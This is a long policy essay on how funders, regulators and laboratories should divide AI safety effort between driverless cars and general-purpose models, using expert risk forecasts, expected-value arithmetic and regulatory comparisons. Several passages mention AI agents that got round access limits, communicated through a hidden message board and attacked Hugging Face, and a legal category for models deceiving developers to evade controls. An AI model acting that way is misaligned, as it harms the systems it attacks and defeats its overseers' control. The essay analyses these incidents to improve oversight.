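Suppose a problem kills 10,000 people a year, the world spends $100 million a year on it, and doubling that sum would solve 5% of it. If progress is proportional to spending, another $10 million, a 10% increase, would solve 0.5% of the problem and save 50 lives a year. If the world already spent $1 billion, the same $10 million would be a 1% increase and would save five. But early spending usually achieves more than later spending. If every doubling solves another 5%, a 10% increase solves about 0.7%, saving 69 lives a year instead of 50.

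Problems can differ greatly in tractability. In examples from 80,000 Hours, doubling the resources spent on a problem might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only another 1% where it is slow. A problem a hundred times larger than another can therefore be no better a use of money.

The test ranks problems, but the foundation has to choose between projects. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a warning that the framework is only a heuristic. Low-ranked problems may contain excellent opportunities, and many projects on highly ranked problems achieve little. Neglectedness is especially easy to misread. A problem may have few people working on it because others have overlooked it, or because others have tried and found nothing useful to do.

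### The Delphi probabilities

Saeri and colleagues, whose Delphi study supplied the five-level severity scale, also asked their 272 experts how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to cause catastrophic outcomes in the five years from late 2025. "Catastrophic" meant the top level of the scale, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming no further precautions specific to AI, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Dangerous capabilities came highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and the centralisation of power at 18.0%.

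If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way because they did not ask for a joint probability and think the outcomes are probably correlated. If every catastrophe instead counted under all the headings, the chance of at least one would be that of the most likely risk, 21.5%. The results are therefore compatible with anything from about one chance in five to near certainty.

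The headings overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helped somebody make a bioweapon would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Their list also includes competition between developers and failures of governance, which could cause the other catastrophes. Experts could have been thinking of the same engineered pandemic when they rated all four headings.

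The financial threshold probably raised the figures too. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). At that rate, losses over five years would exceed $100 billion without any single disaster. Nobody knows how much of the total is due to AI, but an expert who added up losses over the period could have called AI-assisted fraud catastrophic without expecting anyone to die.

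Putting the Delphi figure of 10% into the formula with a million deaths would therefore wrongly imply that the two programmes tie. A $100 billion loss equals fewer than 8,000 deaths at the US government's value of a life, so if that were the catastrophe, programme B would save the equivalent of about eight lives.

Averaging hides further disagreement. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the mean is almost 11%, a figure none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply about the probability of the catastrophic level, particularly for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record.

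The choice of experts also matters. Some nominated themselves, and 20% of the 826 whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of ratings ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to study a danger may well think it is larger than other people do.

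Other surveys show that the answer can depend greatly on who gives it. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked four groups about the long-run effect of human-level AI. In the resulting paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025), the two groups with theoretical interests gave an existential catastrophe a probability of 18% and 24%, while the two more technical groups gave 6% and 8%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a wider gap. Before the event began, the median member of a Harvard audience put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Small changes in the wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain part of that gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend.

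### Other forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) in May and June 2026. It asked about a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability of 16% to 18% by then.

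That is lower than the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. This is probably partly because the Delphi experts were much more worried and partly because they were counting losses that accumulate gradually, which the Institute's question about a single event excludes. The Institute's forecasters most often expected critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks to cause such an event, and they named transport accidents less often.

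The Institute also asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked how likely human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. A *Scientific American* article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, criticised how the survey framed its questions. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question produced similar answers, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for one. It also reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question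 finished the survey, which largely rules out bias from people dropping out but not from people choosing whether to start.

An earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

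| Respondents | Outcome | By | Median probability, unless noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts (2025) | Catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks | 2030 | 21% (mean) |
| AI experts (2026) | One event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters (2026) | The same event | 2050 | 70% |
| General public (2026) | The same event | 2050 | 35% |
| AI experts (2026), slow progress | AI-related deaths of more than 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
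| AI experts (2026), rapid progress | The same catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Concerned experts | AI-caused existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% (group forecast) |
| Sceptics | The same catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% (group forecast) |

These disagreements matter less to the comparison than one might expect for the largest catastrophes. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, and B cuts the risk by 1%, the break-even probability is one in 8,000. The lowest forecast in the table, 0.08%, is more than six times that. At the sceptics' forecast of 0.12%, B would save 96,000 lives in expectation if the catastrophe killed everyone. Anyone who accepts these forecasts and still prefers A must doubt that B could remove 1% of the risk.

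### How much of the risk a grant could remove

Forecasters have given this number much less attention. The Delphi study offers a rough limit, because the experts also rated each risk assuming that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it. The figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21.0% to 12%. Five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

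So the experts expected a worldwide effort to remove about 44% of the risk from dangerous capabilities. If one $10 million grant removed 1% of that risk, it would achieve more than a fiftieth of the reduction they expected from the worldwide effort. That could happen if the grant paid for a method that every developer adopted, but it would be an exceptional result. The comparison is loose because Saeri and colleagues did not define the precautions, and different experts may have imagined very different policies. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask the experts which measures would work.

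A narrower question can produce a more useful answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. Compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, combined with stronger safeguards on models, would then reduce the risk to about 0.4%. With at least 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that reduction of 1.1 percentage points would save at least 1,100 expected lives a year. These estimates are still opinions, but they link particular measures to a reduction in risk, and the foundation could ask the second team for a similar estimate for its own project.

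The share can also be negative. For example, a team studying how a model might help build a weapon could publish something useful to an attacker.

### Arguments for giving the worst outcomes extra weight

Under the formula, eight billion deaths are 8,000 times as bad as a million. Bostrom and Toby Ord, another philosopher, think this badly understates how much worse extinction would be.

Their best-known argument is that extinction would also prevent all future lives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives, so cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million expected lives. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes the same point with a thought experiment from Derek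 Parfit, which compares peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit, unlike most people, thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild, while the second would end human history.

Bostrom and Ord, like Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, point out that nobody could learn from an irreversible failure, so the precautions have to work the first time. This argument doesn't depend on counting future people.

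Even a small risk of ruin becomes large if it is repeated often enough. Someone who takes a 1% chance of losing everything each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century, however good the other years are. Ord, who calls his figures rough judgements, puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, including one in ten from AI that does not share human aims. If every century were equally dangerous, humanity would last about six centuries on average.

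The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price reaches a more modest conclusion without relying on future generations. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the risk was nearer one in 100. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests that even commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights would be a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

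Price concludes that people who want to set the risk aside carry the heavier burden of proof. That is a good reason to investigate, but it is little help in deciding how much to spend. His comparison with aviation also lacks a unit, since nobody knows what the equivalent of one flight would be for an AI system.

The arguments from lost generations, irreversibility and ruin give extra weight only to extinction and permanent collapse, a narrower set of cases than their supporters sometimes suggest. A catastrophe that killed a million people, or even a tenth of humanity, would be terrible, but civilisation would probably recover. The second team can appeal to Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives only if it can explain how its work would affect the chance of extinction or permanent collapse.

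### Objections

With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the break-even probability for programme B falls to one in 100 billion. Nobody has evidence that could show whether the actual probability is slightly above or slightly below that. Critics say that the size of the imagined future therefore determines the result, and the probability is made up. Kasirzadeh observes that societies may never agree on the chance of extinction, but can agree that financial models should resist manipulation and that autonomous vehicles should obey speed limits.

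Price replies that people managing risks always have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a choice. He is right that declining to estimate doesn't avoid the problem, because a foundation that funds the cars is acting as if *prS* were smaller than *L*, whether or not it writes the numbers down. But his argument only defends estimates that rest on some evidence, not trust in a calculation that would give the same answer whatever the evidence showed.

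A related objection is fanaticism. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a large enough prize always outweighs a guaranteed good, however small the chance of winning the prize. Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises to repay him with an astronomical reward. If the man maximises expected value, the stranger can always name a reward big enough to make him hand over the wallet.

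Price answers that AI is a different case, because the probabilities people give for disaster are far from tiny. That is true of *p*, the probability of catastrophe, but the foundation's chance of averting it is *p* times *r*, the share of the risk that its grant removes. If both are 1%, programme B has a one-in-10,000 chance of averting the catastrophe and otherwise saves nobody. If *p* is still 1% but the grant removes only 0.001% of the risk, the chance is one in ten million.

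Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a cut-off. If the foundation ignored anything below one in a million, it would reject that last grant. But a thousand such grants would together have a one-in-10,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, and a larger funder using the same cut-off would accept them as a package. It seems odd for the decision to depend on how many grants a funder considers at once. A funder may still reasonably prefer A because it wants to be fairly sure of helping someone, though that preference is as much about its own record as about the harm.

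Economists usually discount future benefits. At 3% a year, a life saved in 50 years counts a little under a quarter as much as one saved today. The 800,000 lives in the example would count as about 180,000, which is still far more than 1,000. Discounting has a much greater effect on the argument from future generations. Even at 1% a year, all future years together count for about 100 present years. For a population of eight billion, that is about ten billion lifetimes instead of 10¹⁶.

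Ord accepts discounting money, because people expect to be richer later, and discounting for the chance that future people never exist. He rejects discounting lives merely because they come later, arguing that a person's suffering matters as much in one century as in another. Many philosophers agree. But at the level of risk Ord estimates, humanity would last only about six more centuries on average, and the expected number of future lives would be vastly smaller than Bostrom's figure unless the risk fell permanently.

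The last objection concerns what people owe one another. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Its example is misinformation in Kenya, which was already causing harm before today's language models existed. On this view, a company that has wronged someone owes that person a remedy, and helping a larger number of strangers is no substitute.

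This argument is strong when applied to developers and the people their products have harmed. It gives the foundation less reason to prefer cars, because the foundation has wronged nobody and the 1,000 people programme A would save are as anonymous as the victims of a future epidemic. Many of the people most exposed to a global catastrophe would also be poor. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge both projects by the harm they prevent, but adding up harm leaves out some of what people mean by justice.

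### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Critics also worry that attention to existential risk could make people care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second recruited equal numbers from the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were or how great their impact would be.

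The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points, the opposite of what the critics predict. In the third, participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

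The second experiment gave some evidence of distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but after a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested, this fell just short of the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.051). The third experiment repeated the question and found a statistically insignificant rise of 0.11 points. The evidence therefore leans against distraction, but the paper's title states this more firmly than its results support. In a statement from the University of Zurich (2025), Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

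The experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines. Critics are often more concerned about what legislators spend their time on and which projects receive grants. Long-term risks could draw that time and money away from present risks even if nobody's opinions changed. Testing this would require comparing budgets and legislation from before and after existential risk became prominent, and estimating what would have happened otherwise.

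Some campaigners think that talk of extinction harms their own cause. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that try to influence public opinion on AI, so they have practical experience but also a stake in the conclusion. Kasirzadeh similarly suggests that visible progress on present harms could win support for work on long-term risks.

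## Dividing research and oversight between the two kinds of system

The break-even formula compares two projects, but a regulator, laboratory or large funder has to divide a whole budget. Some of the work it might fund would make both driverless cars and general-purpose AI safer, so not all of the budget can be assigned to one or the other.

### Sorting the work

One way to sort projects is to ask whether each would still be worth doing if the other kind of system did not exist.

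| Mainly driverless cars | Both | Mainly general systems |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting pedestrians in heavy rain | Protecting software updates from attackers | Testing whether a model can help build a weapon |
| Recognising closed lanes and officers' hand signals | Investigating incidents and checking that fixes worked | Monitoring groups of agents that exchange messages |
| An emergency stop that no remote command can override | Teaching regulators' staff about machine learning | Limiting what an agent can reach outside its task |

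Research that helps both driverless cars and general-purpose agents should get credit for both benefits. Suppose a project would prevent three expected deaths on the roads and has an even chance of also working for general agents, where it would prevent 20. Its expected value is 3 + 0.5 × 20, or 13 lives, so a project that helps only agents would have to prevent more than 13 expected deaths to beat it. Applicants have a motive to claim that their work is useful for both, so a funder can ask them to name somebody in each field who has agreed to try the result.

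Better documentation of AI models would help with both kinds of system. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build software on models that other people trained, and surveyed 86 more. The developers generally knew what could go wrong but often took too little care when choosing a model, and they complained of poor documentation. The sample is small and leaves out strictly safety-critical software, so it shows little about car makers. But a company that builds a driving system on a general model needs much the same information as one that builds a chatbot. Gao and colleagues also describe UL 3115, safety guidelines from 2026 that cover driverless cars, medical devices and purely digital products, and are meant to work alongside the existing standards for each product.

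### Methods that carry over from cars

UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous vehicles, relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Koopman and Widen point out that whoever writes the case also decides what "safe" means, so a company can be lenient with itself. But UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements from the road that engineers use to improve the system after release. If a safety case assumes that the cars recognise closed lanes, every car that enters one is evidence against the case, even when nobody gets hurt.

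Researchers are adapting safety cases to frontier models. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, that it would behave well although it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. After the break-in at Hugging Face, developers of comparable models can hardly claim that they are unable to carry out a serious cyberattack, and have to rely on one of the other arguments. A safety case for OpenAI's July tests would have assumed that the agents could not communicate. The message board that a team noticed in late May would have disproved that, and somebody responsible for the case would have had a clear reason to stop the tests. (Some people also want a safety case before a laboratory trains a model at all.)

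Compulsory incident reporting also transfers from driverless cars to general-purpose AI, but its main weakness in both fields is that it can miss failures that cause no harm. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for leaving out of its reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian. But the crash rule doesn't cover a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything. California's SB 53 has a similar gap. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require an injury, a death or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI would have had to report it. Both kinds of regulator would learn more if companies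 also had to report near misses, as airlines do.

California issues separate permits for testing a car with a safety driver, testing it without one, and deploying it to the public. NHTSA proposed a voluntary national programme in January 2025, with eligibility criteria, data reporting and independent assessments, according to Mondaq's *Driving into 2026*. A laboratory can similarly give a new model to a few customers first. But that would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in internal tests, so a permit scheme for general models would have to start with internal use.

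Recalls can work for general-purpose models as they do for cars, except for models whose weights are already public. NHTSA can treat a pattern of dangerous behaviour as a defect, and Koopman and Widen note that the agency has not in the past weighed such defects against a vehicle's overall safety record. One recall involved a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. By the same principle, a general-purpose model that attacks strangers would need correcting even if it behaves well on average.

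### Where cars are a poor guide

Regulators can compare a driverless car with a human driver, but even that is harder than it sounds. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, report that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. They also describe hypothetical driverless cars that cause 10% fewer deaths than ordinary cars only because they all have automatic emergency braking, even though the driving software makes them less safe. A general-purpose model would need a separate human benchmark for every task, and no group of people is comparable to 700 copies of an agent attacking a company together.

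In their paper on redefining safety, Koopman and Widen define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which is low overall risk. A fleet that halved road deaths but doubled the number of pedestrians killed could still fail, because it had moved the danger onto people outside the cars. This approach transfers better to AI agents, for which one constraint might be never touching a system outside the assigned task. Engineers can use constraints to decide what to fix, but a funder who can afford to work on only one still has to estimate how much harm each would prevent.

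A driverless car is designed for certain conditions, called its operational design domain, and must detect when it has left them, for example in a sudden downpour when the forecast was sunny. Koopman and Widen warn that machine learning is bad at detecting things that were missing from its training data. If few people in the data wore yellow, the car might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. A general model has no such domain, but a particular deployment can have limits. For example, a bank can give an agent access to ten accounts and use separate software to block the rest. Oversight of general models depends heavily on such access limits, but OpenAI's agents showed that a capable model may find a way round them.

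General-purpose systems fail often enough for people to learn from them, and investigators are working through tens of thousands of incidents. But small failures may not predict large ones. Koopman and Widen have the same worry about driverless cars, because a bad update or a power cut could cause a cluster of severe crashes that a record of minor ones would not have predicted. They also doubt whether miles driven with old software are evidence about the new version. This is a bigger problem for AI laboratories, which replace whole models every few months.

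Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, drew five lessons for AI in general in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer. Failures are hard to predict, and statistical guesses are no substitute for judgement. AI needs continual maintenance, and it can disrupt its surroundings, as when stalled driverless cars block a street.

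Maintenance is easy to leave out of a research budget. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus because its software used the dimensions of an ordinary bus and discarded the laser readings that showed where the articulated bus really was. A fleet that moves to a city with different buses could develop a similar fault even if no one changed the code.

Cummings also wrote that a language model may give you nonsense, while a self-driving car can kill you. That contrast is outdated now that general models can operate other computers, and Waymo's injury record is better than her article suggests. Neither point affects her practical advice, which is that regulators should set operating boundaries, issue permits and employ people who understand the technology, if necessary by paying them more and placing officials in university laboratories.

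### What the law already covers

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models for companies that build on them, among other duties. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, require its withdrawal, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

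The high-risk track covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, whatever kind of AI performs them. The duties on this track were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts, will start on 2 August 2028. For the 16 months before 2 December 2027, the Commission can fine the developer of a general model, but the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to a company that uses the model to reject job applicants. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to that company.

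Driverless cars remain under the EU's vehicle law, which requires an authority to approve a type of vehicle before anyone sells it. Most of the AI Act does not apply to them directly, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. Software that manages road traffic, by contrast, is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

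US regulators have much stronger powers over cars than over frontier AI developers, even though the country does not require federal approval of a type of car before sale. The main duties on frontier AI developers come from states.

| | Driverless cars | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Makers certify that they meet federal standards; California also requires a permit | Large developers publish a safety framework; no permit |
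| Incident reports | To NHTSA, within five days for the most serious crashes | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life; New York (from 2027): 72 hours |
| Stopping a dangerous system | NHTSA can order a recall; California can suspend a permit | Neither state's law creates a power of recall |

SB 53 does cover internal use in one respect, because large developers must give the state regular summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from such use.

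These powers are of little use without staff. NHTSA had 23% fewer employees in the 2026 financial year than in 2025, according to Mallett (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service. In July 2025, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025) reported that the agency was losing staff while investigating both Tesla and Waymo. The U.S. Department of Transportation has requested nearly $1.3 billion for NHTSA in 2027, but that would cover all the agency's road safety work. Federal agencies are also loosening vehicle rules and trying to speed up deployment, and Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes the path to a comprehensive law on driverless cars as uncertain. NHTSA may still have time to rebuild its staff, because driverless services generally operate only in certain cities, as the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations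 for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) notes.

### Where papers, money and people go now

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Almost half were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or training models to behave as intended. Only nine were about controlling models that might misbehave, and three were about biological risk.

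This count cannot show how research divides between cars and general-purpose systems. It classes reliability separately from safety, so a paper on how well cameras work in rain would probably not be included as safety research. It also leaves out preprints, reports and forum posts, where much safety research appears.

Research on general models is uneven. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six universities. They found that company research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, and that there were significant gaps in research on deployed models, including those used in healthcare and finance. A funder who sorts projects only into "cars" and "general systems" could easily miss a general model that gives bad advice in a hospital.

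Charitable funding has grown very fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that gave a total of about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, because some grants appear twice and several of the 2026 figures are plans. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and it wants organisations to be ready for other donors' money.

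Even so, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that revenue from frontier models grew by over 400% in a year, faster than this giving did. Manifund's list also excludes most spending on driverless cars, which comes from companies and transport agencies. Nobody appears to publish a comparable total for the safety of driverless cars.

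The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than the funding. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The author guessed the size of each organisation's staff from its website, LinkedIn and published work. One reader noticed that the author kept revising past figures upwards and suggested that the true number could be 50% to 100% higher. Olson (2026) reckoned in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

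If 1,100 people shared the $1.85 billion, each would have about $1.7 million. With twice as many people, it would still be about $840,000 each. Some of the money pays for computing, but skilled people now seem scarcer than grants. Coefficient Giving also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main constraint is staff time. Funding the training of new researchers may therefore do more good than competing for those who already have jobs.

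### From comparison to shares

A funder should move money towards whichever field would prevent more harm with the next dollar. Suppose that every doubling of total spending in a field prevents the same amount of expected harm, *v*, and that everyone together already spends *x* there. The harm prevented by the next dollar is then:

*v* / (*x* ln 2)

Suppose that doubling the work on general systems would prevent 20 times as much harm as doubling the work on driverless cars, and that charities and governments spend $50 million a year on driverless-car safety. Both figures are invented. In 2025, charities spent $570 million on general systems, about 11 times as much. That ratio is below 20, so the next dollar should have gone to general systems. In 2026 the ratio is 37, so the next dollar should go to cars, even though the assumed danger of each system hasn't changed.

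Anyone who thinks that doubling the work on general systems would prevent more than 37 times as much harm should still fund it. The result also depends on which spending is counted. If car companies spend another $450 million of their own on the same safety problems, the 2026 ratio falls to 3.7 and general systems are again the better choice. The laboratories' own safety spending should be counted too, and would shift the result back towards cars. Without those figures, the formula cannot settle which work to fund, but it shows why a funder has to track what others spend.

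### Three allocations

The table gives one reasonable division for each kind of decision-maker. The numbers are judgements, and the reasons for them matter more than the exact shares.

| | One domain | Both | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle regulator with 50 specialists | 35 | 12 | 3 |
| AI laboratory with 200 safety staff | 30 | 50 | 120 |
| Funder with $100 million | $20 million | $30 million | $50 million |

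The regulator puts most of its specialists on vehicles because the law gives it powers there and nobody else will use them. Perhaps ten of the 35 should work only on checking whether earlier fixes worked. The 12 in the middle column would examine the security of software updates and share incident data with other regulators. The last three would study the general-purpose models starting to appear in cars.

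The laboratory has resources that outsiders lack, such as unreleased models and complete records of what its agents did, so most of its staff should work on containing and monitoring agents and on testing for dangerous abilities, starting with internal tests. Another 50 would investigate incidents, secure the laboratory's own systems and write the documentation that other developers need. The remaining 30 would work with hospitals, banks and other customers on the failures that Strauss and colleagues found to be neglected. This group can be smaller because those customers know their own work better than the laboratory does.

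The funder should look for work that companies have little reason to pay for. Half its money goes to general systems, preferably for independent testing and training new researchers. The $20 million for single domains would go mainly to DNA screening and to keeping attackers from taking control of driverless fleets. Work on cameras is a lower priority, because a robotaxi company whose cars fail to see pedestrians soon loses its permits and passengers.

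The foundation can fund only one of its two proposals. The rain project addresses few injuries in Waymo's fleet, and car companies have the data and a strong motive to do the work themselves. That favours the general-systems team, provided it can explain how its results would reduce the risk. The foundation could commit the full $10 million but pay $2 million in the first year, and release the other $8 million only if a developer or regulator has agreed to use the results. The car team would have a much stronger case if it proposed the emergency stop instead.

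### When to change the division

A failure that recurs after being declared fixed is the clearest sign that effort is badly allocated. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses and entering closed lanes after recalls meant to prevent both. After even one such repeat, a regulator should move staff from approving new services to testing remedies, and hold back any expansion that depends on the remedy.

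Near misses that reach further each time are another warning, and OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack followed this pattern. A laboratory should treat any agent that crosses a new boundary as a reason to reassign people at once. For routine near misses, it can wait until the count is unusually high. If a laboratory normally has two a quarter, chance alone would produce six or more in fewer than 2% of quarters, so six should prompt a review. An increase may also mean that staff have become better at noticing problems, so the laboratory should check for this before moving anyone.

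It is hard to tell when money is following publicity, because a famous incident can also be good evidence. The Hugging Face attack was a strong reason to spend more on monitoring groups of agents, but it did not make every project labelled "AI safety" more valuable. The distinction matters more when funders decide quickly. Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. That speed lets it act promptly on new evidence but leaves little time to reconsider. A funder can guard against following publicity by writing down in advance what evidence would change its priorities, then checking whether an incident supplied it.

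Changes in other funders' giving and in the law should also trigger a review. If total giving to one field doubles, the next dollar there may be worth about half as much, and if a large funder leaves, the next dollar may be worth much more. When the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems take effect in December 2027, companies will have to pay for some work that charities might be funding now.

Research teams need years to hire and train people, so moving the whole budget after every incident would waste much of it. A funder could keep about a fifth of its money unassigned so that it can respond to new evidence, and review the rest once a year. A regulator cannot easily hold staff in reserve, but it can train some of them to work on both kinds of system.

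## Whether safety research should come before more capable systems

A laboratory with 120 people working on the safety of its general-purpose models still has to decide whether to wait for their results before it builds a more capable one. Waiting may prevent irreparable harm, but it also delays any good the new model would do and may let a rival get ahead. Regulators face a similar decision when they set the conditions for a licence. The foundation has no models to hold back, but research that takes ten years is worth much less to it if every laboratory will have moved to more capable models in two.

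### Four policies

People who want safety to come first may favour quite different policies. The strictest is to build nothing more capable until someone has shown it would be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want something close to this. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

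The difficulty with this policy is deciding what would count as evidence that a system is safe. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. It can't drive those miles until it is allowed on the road. There is no agreed measure comparable to miles driven for testing a superintelligent system.

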